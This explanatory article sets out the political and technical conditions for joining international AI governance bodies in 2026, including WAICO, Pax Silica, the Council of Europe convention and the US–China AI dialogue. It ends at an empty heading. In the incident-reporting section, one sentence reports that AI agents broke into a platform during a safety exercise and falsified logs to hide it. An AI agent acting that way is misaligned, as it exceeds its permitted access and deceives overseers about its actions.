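# Political and technical conditions for joining an international AI body

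## The dispute and the bodies that exist in 2026

An international AI body is an intergovernmental organisation, existing or proposed, that sets, monitors or coordinates rules for advanced AI. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, covers forty-nine proposals for such bodies. People who want one disagree about which states it should admit. The disagreement is clearest over whether to admit China and over two clauses that a founding treaty might contain.

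Suppose the first clause opens membership to states that hold competitive elections and respect human rights. The second opens it to any state that reports its largest AI training runs (the long computations that produce an AI model) and admits inspectors to the data centres that run them. China, a one-party state, could not meet the first clause without changing its political system. It could meet the second with the same party in power, if its leaders were willing to let the inspectors in.

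The first clause is a political criterion, an entry condition about how a state is governed or treats people. The second is a technical condition, one about AI safety, security, reporting or inspection that a state could meet without changing its political system. Technical conditions aren't necessarily easy to meet, since a government might find it far harder to open a data centre to foreigners than to sign a declaration about democracy.

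Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, so a system that qualifies one year may not qualify the next. Regime type is the kind of political system a state has, ranging from liberal democracy to closed autocracy, where citizens have no real choice of who governs. Verification is how parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it. The second clause depends on verification, because a promise to report training runs is worth little if nobody can detect unreported ones.

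Either clause has a drawback. The first would have the body write rules for frontier AI without China, one of the main countries developing it. *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, from Kenya's public broadcaster KBC, puts China's core AI industries at over 1.2 trillion yuan (about 175 billion US dollars) in 2025, with more than 6,200 AI companies. The second clause would give a vote to a government whose surveillance of its own citizens is among the reasons people propose the first.

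### What a member gets

A member of an international organisation normally has a vote, or at least a part in reaching consensus. It also sees draft rules while they can still change and the reports that other members file, which outsiders don't see. Some organisations provide training, money or equipment. Membership also gives a government standing as one of those who decide. UN Secretary-General António Guterres appealed to this in Shanghai in July 2026 when he told his audience, as KBC reported, that "every nation needs a seat at the table."

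An entry condition limits these goods to the states that meet it, and gives a state that wants to join some reason to change. How much the state will change depends on how badly it wants the goods. A state that can found its own organisation, as China now has, may not want them very badly.

### The bodies with a values test, and the United Nations

*International AI Institutions* uses "international institution" to cover formal organisations with a founding document, small secretariats that support a treaty, and informal groups such as the G7. Present AI bodies span that range.

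Several of them grew out of existing groups of democracies. The OECD, whose members are mostly rich democracies, issued AI principles in 2019. A group of mostly advanced economies launched the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) in 2020, and the G7 followed in 2023 with the Hiroshima process, which produced a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. In November 2024 the United States launched an international network of AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, describe GPAI membership as in effect a declaration of political kinship, because the founders defined it by human rights and shared democratic values. *International AI Institutions* notes a practical advantage of small clubs like the OECD and the G7, which can often move faster towards policy because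 their members already agree on much.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has the most legally developed conditions for joining. Its treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law went before its ministers in May 2024, and in the preamble the signatories recognise the value of extending co-operation to other states that share the same values (Council of Europe, 2024). Eleven non-member states took part in the drafting, among them the United States, Japan, Argentina and Israel. The Council of Europe explains that, under Article 31, its Committee of Ministers may invite any other non-member to join after the convention has entered into force, once it has consulted the parties and obtained their unanimous consent. Engadget's *The US, UK, EU and other major nations have signed a landmark* reports a more welcoming official position, that any country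 will be eligible if it commits to comply. Both accounts can be true, but under the treaty text a single party can block a state that has made that commitment.

As of mid-2026, no outsider could try that route yet. The convention enters into force three months after five parties have ratified it, at least three of them Council of Europe members. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* records the EU's ratification on 15 May 2026, with no date of entry into force beside it.

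The United Nations admits states to its AI work without any test of this kind. In August 2025 it established a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments meet, and an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose members are individual experts rather than states. The first Dialogue took place in Geneva in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*.

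### WAICO

Premier Li Qiang of China proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, where it will be based. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) names Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among the signatories. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* adds Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, and counts ten African and twelve Asian founders. *Waico*, an October opinion piece in The Business Times, points out that no G7 or EU country signed.

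More governments followed within weeks. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July. Georgia and Tanzania signed the same day and Dominica the day before, according to *多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026), from the Chinese service of Russia's Sputnik agency (俄罗斯卫星通讯社). By August the total was 38, according to The Next Web, citing the South China Morning Post. The Next Web also describes a draft US letter, unsent at the time, urging partner states to protect Pax Silica, a US-led grouping, by avoiding "duplicative initiatives". Some governments, however, have already joined initiatives on both sides of the dispute. Georgia signed the Council of Europe convention in September 2024, and Brazil and Serbia had joined GPAI before they signed in Shanghai.

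The agreement's stated purposes, as Xinhua summarises them, are broad: to uphold the purposes of the UN Charter and promote cooperation so that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair". RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from a grouping of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities, lists more concrete aims: wider access to AI technologies and services, harmonised technical standards, systems that work with one another, and support for open-source software. These are largely development aims, and the notice does not list inspection of frontier AI developers among the organisation's functions.

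Chinese officials have consistently invited other countries to join. At the proposal stage, the foreign ministry official Ma Zhaoxu described membership as open to any willing government, as Outlook Business reported in *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. In November 2026 the ministry's spokesman Guo Jiakun again invited more countries to join, as the Chinese business outlet Yicai (第一财经) reported in *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026). The roster includes both Brazil and Belarus, which suggests regime neutrality, the practice of admitting states regardless of regime type. However, a spokesman's invitation is weaker evidence than an admission rule in operation, and by that date China was counting all 38 signatories as founders. The organisation has yet to show how it treats a later applicant that its leading members dislike.

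SESEC, a European office that follows Chinese standardisation, describes WAICO's structure in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. A Council of the members takes decisions, a Secretariat carries them out, and the Council may grant observer status to any non-member state.

Magliveras (2026), a professor of public international law at the University of the Aegean, explains that Article 7 requires two-thirds of the Council's members for a quorum and calls for decisions by consensus. If every effort to reach consensus fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide. With 29 members, the quorum would be 20, and 14 votes would carry a decision if all 20 voted (Magliveras gives 13, which is just short of two-thirds). He is more worried about Article 15, under which the agreement enters into force after only three ratifications. Two governments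 would then make up two-thirds of the Council and could make decisions, perhaps including on the rules of procedure, before the other 35 or so join.

A signature signals an intention to join, whereas ratification or acceptance binds the state. China's legislature decided to ratify the agreement on 6 November 2026, according to the Beijing Daily's notice, *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026). Three days later, Guo said that China was the first to do so. Russia's government then accepted the agreement and told its foreign ministry to notify Beijing, according to Tatar-inform's *Кабмин РФ принял соглашение о создании всемирной организации по ИИ*. *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*, published by the Russian business site Клерк.ру, says that the agreement took effect on 26 November. It gives the same date for Russia's decree of acceptance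 and probably confuses the two, because the agreement needs three states to take effect and China and Russia are only two. Unless a third state has ratified without much notice, WAICO ended November with 38 founding members and no treaty in force. This is consistent with Guo's remarks about advancing the preparations and getting the organisation into operation.

### Fifteen arrangements compared

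Guey and colleagues wanted to know whether the way a body admits members goes together with what it is for. They picked fifteen AI governance instruments and institutions, some of them texts with no membership of their own, and sorted each by its gate: values-gated, capability-gated, regional, universal-open or, for a few, simply a club. They then scored the emphasis each one places on a set of principles at 0, 0.5 or 1, and combined five of those scores into an index:

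orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

The index can run from −2, for a text wholly about rights and safety, to +3. A separate breadth score runs from 0 for a narrow club to 1 for a universal body. These are nine of the fifteen, with the codes and scores of Guey and colleagues:

| Arrangement | Entry | Orientation | Breadth |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO (as proposed) | universal-open | +2.0 | 1.00 |
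| UNESCO Recommendation on AI Ethics | universal-open | +1.0 | 1.00 |
| UN Dialogue and Scientific Panel | universal-open | 0.0 | 1.00 |
| OECD AI Principles | capability-gated | −1.0 | 0.50 |
| GPAI | values-gated | −1.0 | 0.50 |
| Network of AI safety institutes | values-gated | −1.0 | 0.25 |
| G7 Hiroshima process | values-gated | −1.5 | 0.30 |
| Council of Europe AI convention | values-gated | −1.5 | 0.40 |
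| EU AI Act | regional | −2.0 | 0.33 |

The bodies that screen members by shared values also lean towards rights and safety. All four values-gated cases score below zero, averaging −1.25, while the four universal-open cases average a little over +1. The paper's main conclusion is that no established multilateral body shares WAICO's combination of membership open to any sovereign state, no values test and an agenda that puts development first. The only case near it on the paper's map is China's own Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023, a declaration with no members.

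I would not put much weight on the averages. Two of the four universal-open cases are Chinese proposals, and without them the average falls to +0.5, based on only two cases. The paper covers fifteen cases, chosen for their prominence and to cover the main blocs, while an earlier inventory found more than a hundred institutions. It reports no test of whether a second coder would give the same scores. Four of the five authors work at Tsinghua University in Beijing and the fifth works in Rio de Janeiro. That doesn't make the scores wrong, and the data are available for others to check, but the affiliations are relevant because the finding favors a Chinese initiative.

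The paper's timing is also a problem. It dates from June 2026, a month before the signing, so its authors coded WAICO from founding statements and most of the Western bodies from finished texts. They acknowledge that declarations of intent tend to be broader and friendlier than law. Part of the coding is already out of date. They gave WAICO one point out of five for formal machinery, but the July agreement supplies a charter, a secretariat and voting rules, at least on paper. To their credit, they also predicted a membership weighted towards developing countries, which the list of signatories bears out, and little overlap with GPAI, to which Brazil and Serbia are exceptions.

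The index has a more awkward flaw for choosing between the two imagined clauses, because it adds together rights and safety, which the two camps want to separate. A body that demanded strict safety inspections and ignored human rights would get the same score as one that did the reverse. The entry codes also have no category for a state that joins by accepting reporting and inspection. None of the fifteen arrangements, including WAICO, admits states this way, so the second clause has no working example among the AI bodies of 2026.

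## What political criteria ask of a state

People use the term "political criterion" for at least four different demands, and a state can meet one while failing another at the same time. A treaty clause about elections and human rights would be only one example.

| Test | What it asks | How a state passes |
|---|---|---|
| Regime test | Is the state a democracy? | By having the required institutions, such as free elections and independent courts |
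| Conduct test | Does the state do one defined thing? | By stopping the practice, or never starting it |
| Declaration of values | Will the state put its name to certain values? | By signing |
| Alignment test | Which power does the state side with? | By joining one camp, and perhaps by staying out of the other |

China would fail a regime test for as long as one party rules. It could pass a conduct test under the same party if its leaders gave up the practice in question. It could sign a declaration of values at any time, and in a sense it already has, because in June 2019 the G20, of which China is a member, endorsed AI principles that include respect for "the rule of law, human rights and democratic values". An alignment test set by the United States would exclude even a democratic China if the two countries remained rivals.

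An alignment test isn't strictly a political criterion. This section discusses it because governments often describe their friends as countries that share their values, and an outsider can't easily tell whether a state was admitted for its alignment or its values.

### Regime tests in the EU and the OECD

In June 1993 the leaders of the European Community, soon to become the EU, met in Copenhagen and agreed on requirements for new members. The political clause of these Copenhagen criteria requires a candidate to have achieved "stability of institutions guaranteeing democracy, the rule of law, human rights" and respect for minorities. Other clauses cover a functioning market economy and the obligations of membership.

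The reference to institutions makes this a test of the political system. To pass, a state needs courts, a parliament and electoral bodies that would go on working if the opposition won. Holding one clean election or releasing some prisoners is not enough.

The leaders attached no score or threshold to the political criteria, and no democracy index determines whether a candidate meets them. The European Commission reports on each candidate's progress, but the member governments decide, and each of them has a veto. They have sometimes disagreed about what the rule of law requires.

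Turkey shows how much room that leaves. In October 2004 the Commission concluded that Turkey "sufficiently" fulfilled the political criteria, and membership talks opened a year later. By June 2018 the member governments had declared the talks at a standstill. In between, Turkey had gone through an attempted coup, two years of emergency rule and a new constitution that concentrated power in the presidency. But the Commission's "sufficiently" in 2004 probably reflected the direction Turkey was moving in as well as the institutions it had.

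The OECD's political criterion is like-mindedness, its term for sharing its members' basic political and economic values. The term doesn't appear in the OECD Convention, the founding treaty that twenty states signed in December 1960. Article 16 allows the organisation's Council to invite, by unanimous decision, any government prepared to assume the obligations of membership. The preamble mentions individual liberty, but no article makes democracy a condition.

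Like-mindedness became an explicit criterion much later. In 2004 a working group chaired by Seiichiro Noboru, Japan's ambassador to the OECD, proposed four criteria for choosing new members: like-mindedness, a country's weight in the world economy, mutual benefit, and global considerations such as regional balance. The Noboru report explained like-mindedness as a market-based economy and democratic principles. In 2017 ministers adopted a framework for considering prospective members based on evidence about their economic and public governance, capacity to take part in the OECD's work, adherence to OECD instruments and commitment to the members' values.

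Neither document changed the unanimity rule, so in practice a country is like-minded if every existing member will treat it as such. The members can therefore admit a dictatorship if they all agree, and any one of them can block a democracy.

The OECD accepted three dictatorships as founding members. When it came into being on 30 September 1961, Franco ruled Spain, Salazar ruled Portugal, and the officers who had seized power in Turkey the year before governed that country. Thirteen days earlier, those officers had hanged Adnan Menderes, the elected prime minister they had overthrown. Portugal and Turkey also belonged to NATO, and Spain hosted American bases.

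The European Economic Community, the EU's forerunner, took a different approach at almost the same time. In a December 1961 report for its parliamentary assembly, the German Social Democrat Willi Birkelbach argued that states without democratic legitimacy could not expect admission. Two months later, Franco's government asked for an association that would lead to membership. Spain got a trade agreement in 1970 and no closer tie while Franco lived. Its regime was the same in both cases, so regime type can't explain why one organisation admitted Spain and the other didn't.

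I would be careful about relying too much on 1961, though, because Spain, Portugal and Turkey had all belonged to the OECD's predecessor, so nobody was assessing them as newcomers, and nobody had yet written like-mindedness down as a criterion. Russia is a better test. In 2007, three years after the Noboru report, the OECD opened accession talks with Russia, whose government had already taken control of national television and abolished the direct election of regional governors. Russian democracy deteriorated over the next seven years, but the members did not suspend the talks until March 2014, in response to Russia's annexation of Crimea from neighbouring Ukraine.

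### Conduct tests

A conduct test covers one practice, not the rest of a state's political system. For example, in Resolution 1044 of 1994, the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly called for the Council to admit only states willing to ratify Protocol No. 6 to the European Convention on Human Rights, which abolishes the death penalty in peacetime.

If a conduct test required states to have abolished capital punishment, the United States and Japan would fail it despite being democracies, while an autocracy that had abolished it would pass. A conduct test can therefore be stricter than a regime test for some democracies and easier for some autocracies. This may be why it appeals to people who want human rights in the entry conditions but also want China to have some way of meeting them.

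Outsiders can also check a state's conduct more directly than its type of government, at least when the conduct is visible. Russia joined the Council of Europe in February 1996 after promising an immediate moratorium on executions, but continued to execute prisoners that year. The Council's Assembly could cite particular executions as breaches of the promise without deciding whether Russia was a democracy. A limit on AI-enabled mass surveillance would also be a test of conduct, but such surveillance is much harder to define and observe than executions are.

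### Declarations of values

GPAI's founding statement of June 2020 appeals to "our shared democratic values", but the founders set out no test of whether a signatory had those values at home.

Singapore was one of the founders. It holds regular elections that opposition parties contest, but the People's Action Party has governed since 1959 and the law gives ministers wide powers over speech and assembly. Whether Singapore passes a regime test depends on whether the test requires contested elections or a realistic chance that the government will lose one. It would fail a conduct test on the death penalty, because it hangs people for drug trafficking. It has signed GPAI's declaration and was among the first signatories of Pax Silica, the US-led group on AI supply chains. A negotiator would therefore learn very little from being told that Singapore meets "political criteria".

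A declaration's values don't have to be liberal. In June 2026 the United States and its partners signed an AI Opportunity Statement, a separate text connected with Pax Silica. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises it as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI. The Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the AI Opportunity Partnership* describes a shared approach based on pro-innovation regulation, support for entrepreneurs and research. An authoritarian government can easily sign such a statement, but a democracy that favours strict AI regulation might hesitate.

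The Council of Europe's AI convention is legally binding, so joining it commits a state to more than signing a non-binding declaration does. Under Article 4, each party must keep activities involving AI systems consistent with its human rights obligations. Under Article 5, it must seek to ensure that nobody uses AI to undermine democratic institutions. These duties concern conduct, but they apply only after a state has joined.

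The convention sets no written political test for joining. The EU, members of the Council of Europe and the non-members that helped draft the text may sign it. Any other state needs an invitation under Article 31, which any existing party can block. Once the parties have consented, the Committee of Ministers, where the Council of Europe's governments sit, must approve the invitation by a two-thirds majority that includes the vote of every party represented there.

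Article 31 does not require the applicant to be a democracy. The only guidance is the preamble's mention of shared values, which each party can interpret as it likes. The rule also treats states with similar regimes differently. Azerbaijan, where the presidency passed from father to son in 2003, can sign as of right because it belongs to the Council of Europe, whereas Singapore would need the consent of every party.

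### Alignment and Pax Silica

ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) counts seven signatories of the Pax Silica Declaration at its launch in December 2025 and 25 by August 2026. The members work together on minerals, chips, energy and AI infrastructure. They don't set safety rules for frontier AI, so Pax Silica is at most related to the bodies discussed here, but it is the clearest recent case of states being admitted for their political alignment.

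Asia Times quotes State Department descriptions that refer to "allies and trusted partners" and "aligned nations". The department also insisted at the outset that the partnership was "not about isolating others", according to The Tribune's *US forms Pax Silica with allies*.

Ten participants went further on 15 November 2026 and signed the San Francisco Declaration, whose text appears in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). The signatories call themselves "aligned partners", agree to protect sensitive technologies from "hostile actors", and resolve to set up working groups on subjects such as supply chains and security. The text doesn't mention democracy or human rights. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates signed it alongside the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan. Hereditary rulers govern both Gulf states, and neither allows political parties.

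Washington may have wanted more than alignment from its Gulf partners. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state who runs the initiative, said that partners, including those in the Gulf, would have to "implement very specific, pretty strict standards", according to a report carried by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange with a news feed. The source is weak and does not specify the standards. If the remark is accurate, the United States was prepared to admit monarchies on security terms without asking them to change their political systems. That would be close to what supporters of technical conditions propose for China, although the Gulf states, unlike China, are American partners.

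The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) announced in June that the Commission had signed for the EU too, to improve coordination among "trusted allies and partners". The EU thus requires democratic institutions of any state that wants to join it, but works with Gulf monarchies in Pax Silica, which has no such requirement. I don't think that is necessarily hypocritical. EU members make law for one another, whereas Pax Silica is non-binding, and it seems reasonable to ask more of a state that will help write your laws. But a government's support for a political criterion in one organisation is therefore poor evidence that it will insist on one elsewhere.

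Kazakhstan tested whether a state could join both American and Chinese AI groups. Its AI minister signed the Pax Silica Declaration in Washington about three weeks before the country signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai. *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, recounts both signings and attributes the choice to Kazakhstan's need for technology from both powers and its wish for a say in the rules.

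The State Department responded to this sort of hedging with a draft letter against "duplicative initiatives". The letter was addressed to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement, according to *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (Martina, 2026), a Reuters report of 14 August. It said that a state could not combine the Pax Silica Declaration with membership of initiatives whose "expectations conflict with our own". The draft named neither China nor WAICO, but a US official told Martina that its purpose was to make clear that "you can't have it both ways". States that joined the Chinese framework would face exclusion from the American one.

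It is unclear whether the letter was ever sent. The Next Web described it as still unsent in August. The draft had no date, the State Department declined to comment, and Martina could not establish when officials meant to send it or whether they might still amend it. RUSI still counted Kazakhstan in both groups in October, and no public confirmation of the letter had appeared by the end of November. The draft is therefore safer to treat as evidence of what some American officials wanted than as a rule that Pax Silica applies.

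The letter met resistance while it was still a draft. bne IntelliNews' *US effort to pressure Central Asian states on AI development falling flat* (2026) reports critical reactions in Kazakhstan and in Uzbekistan, which had signed up to WAICO while seeking closer cooperation with Washington. The Next Web's *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* cites the China analyst Rui Ma, who warned that the United States might lose more than it gained from the letter, since alliances are not permanent and incentives change.

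Kazakhstan could satisfy the letter by withdrawing from WAICO, without changing how it treats journalists or opposition politicians. An alignment test like this encourages a government to change its foreign policy, whereas a regime test would give it a reason to treat its citizens better if it wanted membership enough.

### How much alignment explains

The political scientist Christina Davis argues in *Discriminatory Clubs* (2023) that governments use admission to international organisations to favour their friends and keep out their rivals, even when an organisation's official business is trade or economic policy. Vague entry criteria and a vote by existing members make this easy. The OECD is one of her main cases.

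Her statistical evidence includes work with Tyler Pratt on membership of economic organisations since the Second World War. They measured alignment by whether states had alliances with existing members and how similarly they voted in the UN General Assembly. States more closely aligned with members were more likely to join, after allowing for economic ties such as trade.

Davis and Pratt also estimated how much of the pattern geopolitical alignment could explain. They used a finite mixture model, which treats some membership decisions as following an economic logic and others a geopolitical one, and estimates the share of decisions that each logic fits better. The geopolitical logic was the better fit for nearly half of them.

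That share is large for organisations meant to deal with economics. But the comparison is between geopolitics and economic interest, and doesn't directly test alignment against stated criteria such as democracy, so it can't show that half of all admissions ignored the official rules. Democracies also tend to ally with one another and vote alike at the UN, which makes it hard to separate a preference for democracies from a preference for friendly states. Some of the effect may also come from states choosing organisations where they already have friends, because a state that never applies looks much the same in membership data as one that would have been refused.

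Franco's Spain and Qatar were both autocracies on friendly terms with the United States, and both got in, Spain to the OECD and Qatar to Pax Silica. These cases help separate the effect of regime type from that of alignment, which the statistics can't do. Together with Davis's results, they make me fairly confident that when members apply a political criterion by vote, they will apply it more leniently to friendly states.

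If the members of an international AI body had to vote on whether an applicant met a technical condition, such as having adequate inspection arrangements, they could be lenient with an ally and demanding with a rival, just as they could when judging a political condition such as fair elections. Under Article IX of the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, any state may join at any time without an admission vote. A body that copied this rule could not turn away a state it distrusted, and would have to rely on inspections after that state had joined.

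## What makes a condition technical, and what China has accepted

Treaty drafters who rely on inspection still have to decide which conditions are technical. Some governments, for example, couldn't pass a law protecting whistleblowers without changing how they rule, even though such a law looks like a safety measure. Three tests, devised for this reference, help to sort such cases. No treaty uses them in this form.

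A condition counts as technical if it passes three tests. It passes the purpose test if breaking it would defeat the purpose of the agreement, the neutrality test if a state with any type of regime could meet it, and the evidence test if outsiders can judge compliance from documents, instruments or inspection.

The result of the purpose test depends on the agreement. A ban on mass surveillance would be central to a human rights treaty like the Council of Europe's, but marginal to a treaty about safety. The table assumes an agreement meant to stop frontier AI from causing disasters across borders through accident or misuse.

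| Condition | Would a breach defeat the agreement? | Could any regime type meet it? | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of large computing clusters | Yes | Yes | Yes, for large sites |
| Inspection of data centres | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Incident reporting | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Security of model weights | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Independent national regulator | Indirectly | Depends on whom it must be independent of | Mostly on paper |
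| Legal protection for whistleblowers | Indirectly | Only in a narrow version | Partly |
| Ban on mass surveillance | No | In principle | With difficulty |

A register would record where each large cluster is, who owns it and which chips it contains. A hidden cluster could run the training that the agreement limits. A one-party state can compile the register as easily as a democracy can, and perhaps more easily if it licenses the operators. Outsiders can compare the entries with chip sales, electricity use and satellite images.

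Deciding what counts as large is difficult. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10^25 calculations. An AI chip of the Nvidia H100 generation can do roughly 10^15 a second at its peak. If a developer gets 40 per cent of that in practice, 10,000 chips do 4 × 10^18 a second and reach the EU threshold in about 29 days. Two thousand chips would take about five months. A register that started at 10,000 chips would therefore miss a developer who used fewer chips for longer. It would also miss one who spread the work over several smaller sites.

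It is easier to judge whether a government accepts inspection of its data centres, because it either lets the inspectors in or doesn't. Many data centres hold commercial or military secrets, but that is a problem for democracies too. The Chemical Weapons Convention handles the same problem through "managed access", which lets the host cover sensitive equipment while inspectors check compliance. Letting inspectors in doesn't settle whether they could find what a closed state had set out to hide.

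Incident reporting is harder to verify, since an unreported incident may leave no trace abroad. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says that the American and Chinese governments would each first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one government tells the other. Company records may also be unreliable. VOA, citing Reuters, reports that nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs.

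Model weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them has the model. A state that let thieves take a dangerous model's weights would undo any limits it had accepted on the model's use. Auditors can check the security around the weights and try to break in, though a successful theft might go unnoticed. Secrecy would be particularly difficult for China because many of its leading companies publish their weights. China could change this business and industrial policy without changing its political system, but a condition requiring secrecy might still be a bigger sacrifice for China than for the United States.

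### Where the line blurs

A national regulator and a whistleblower law both help outsiders trust what a state reports. But the agreement is about limits on training, and a state could keep all of them without having either. Supporters would answer that nobody could then know it was keeping the limits. This is a good argument for including both conditions, but it doesn't make them politically neutral.

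Whether a state can accept a condition requiring an independent AI regulator depends largely on what "independent" means. Any state can set up an agency that is independent of AI companies. But in a one-party state, an agency that can overrule the government would need a freedom from the ruling party that no other office has. Treaties have required the narrower kind of independence. The 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety, which China ratified in 1996, requires an effective separation between a country's nuclear regulator and the organisations that promote or use nuclear energy.

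Whistleblower protection can also be either a technical or a political condition. China's work safety law already gives people a right to report hazards to the authorities. An engineer who told foreign inspectors about a secret training run, however, could be prosecuted for revealing state secrets. A treaty might include a limited protection, such as a promise not to punish anyone for answering an inspector's questions. Outsiders could read the resulting law, but would find it hard to tell whether a court would enforce it against the government. A general right to expose official wrongdoing, with judges willing to uphold it, is a political condition even when safety experts propose it.

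The surveillance ban fails the purpose test for a safety agreement, because a government could watch its whole population with AI and still register every cluster and report every accident. The ban is a conduct test, and it has to be justified on grounds other than the safety of the models. It would pass the purpose test if the agreement's purpose included protecting human rights. But then the disagreement about entry conditions would become a disagreement about what the body is for, and it's probably better to have that disagreement openly.

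### What China has signed

China could accept registration, inspection, incident reporting and the protection of model weights while keeping one-party rule. Its past commitments are the best available guide to whether it would accept them.

China has so far accepted mostly declarations on AI. In November 2023, at Bletchley Park in England, it joined 27 other countries and the EU in a statement that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The Bletchley Declaration does not require its signatories to report anything or admit inspectors. Chinese officials attended the follow-up meeting in Seoul in May 2024, but China did not sign the ministerial statement, which set out plans to identify shared thresholds for severe risks.

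Xi Jinping announced China's Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before Bletchley. It calls for a risk-based testing and assessment system, and for AI to remain under human control. It also asserts that all countries, "regardless of their size, strength, or social system", have an equal right to develop AI, which amounts to rejecting any membership condition based on a country's political system. China published a longer Action Plan in July 2025, at the Shanghai conference where Li Qiang proposed WAICO. The plan adds calls to share information about AI risks and cooperate on emergency response, but neither document provides for inspectors.

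China has had domestic rules on generative AI since 2023 and has since updated them to cover human-like AI services (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*). So it has officials who could collect reports from developers, although much of what the rules restrict is political content.

Outside AI, China has accepted international inspections. It ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 and has received hundreds of visits from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, whose inspectors check chemical plants as well as former weapons sites. The convention also lets a member demand a "challenge inspection" at any site in another member's territory. No member has ever demanded one, so nobody knows how China would respond.

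China has accepted nuclear safeguards, the checks that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) makes on nuclear material, more cautiously. The Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't require China to accept them, because China is one of the five nuclear powers that the treaty recognises. But in 1988 China signed a voluntary agreement that lets the agency inspect civil facilities that China lists. In 2002 it became the first of the five to bring into force an additional protocol, which gives the agency more information. China also used to publish its stocks of civil plutonium through the IAEA each year, but it stopped after 2017, and no treaty obliged it to continue.

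China and the United States signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on the same day in 1996, and neither has ratified it. China hosts some of the treaty's monitoring stations, which detect explosions elsewhere, but on-site inspections cannot begin until the treaty enters into force.

This record is evidence against the claim that a closed autocracy never lets foreign inspectors in, but it doesn't show that China would open its AI data centres. China gave up little military advantage by renouncing chemical weapons, and under the nuclear agreement it chooses which sites to offer. In frontier AI, however, it is trying to catch up with a rival. The test-ban treaty may be the closer parallel, and China has held off ratifying it for as long as the United States has.

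China has also broken off arms control talks over issues unrelated to arms control. In July 2024 it suspended consultations with the United States on nuclear weapons to protest American arms sales to Taiwan. A technical agreement could fail in the same way, even if both sides were keeping its terms.

### The US–China AI dialogue

MacCarthy and Schonander trace official contacts on AI between the United States and China to a government meeting in Geneva in May 2024. That November, the two countries agreed not to delegate decisions about nuclear weapons to AI. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) cites this agreement as a precedent for wider talks, but the promise is narrow. Neither government had much reason to want AI to make those decisions, and neither can check whether the other is keeping the promise.

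A broader arrangement followed Xi's visit to the White House in late September 2026. The two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to create a separate channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Greek technology site InfoCom (2026) noted that the White House had not said when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it or what information each side would share.

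Beijing welcomed the arrangement. Guo Jiakun of the foreign ministry called dialogue with Washington an "important pathway" and repeated that the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. According to the same report, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent thought the talks might cover subjects including AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups.

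In November, Bessent told a meeting of the National Committee on US-China Relations that the dialogue now existed, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state agency Sputnik. He said he expected the two countries to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", and that they were still establishing the warning channel. By early December neither government appeared to have published any results from a November session.

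By the three tests, a working incident channel would be a technical commitment, and the first China had made to another state on advanced AI. It would be weak, with no inspections and no penalty for failing to report. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks the summit's limited results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. IFP, a Washington think tank, wants the dialogue to go further. It recommends that the US government use the talks to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and prepare ways to verify them.

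### Amodei's four levels

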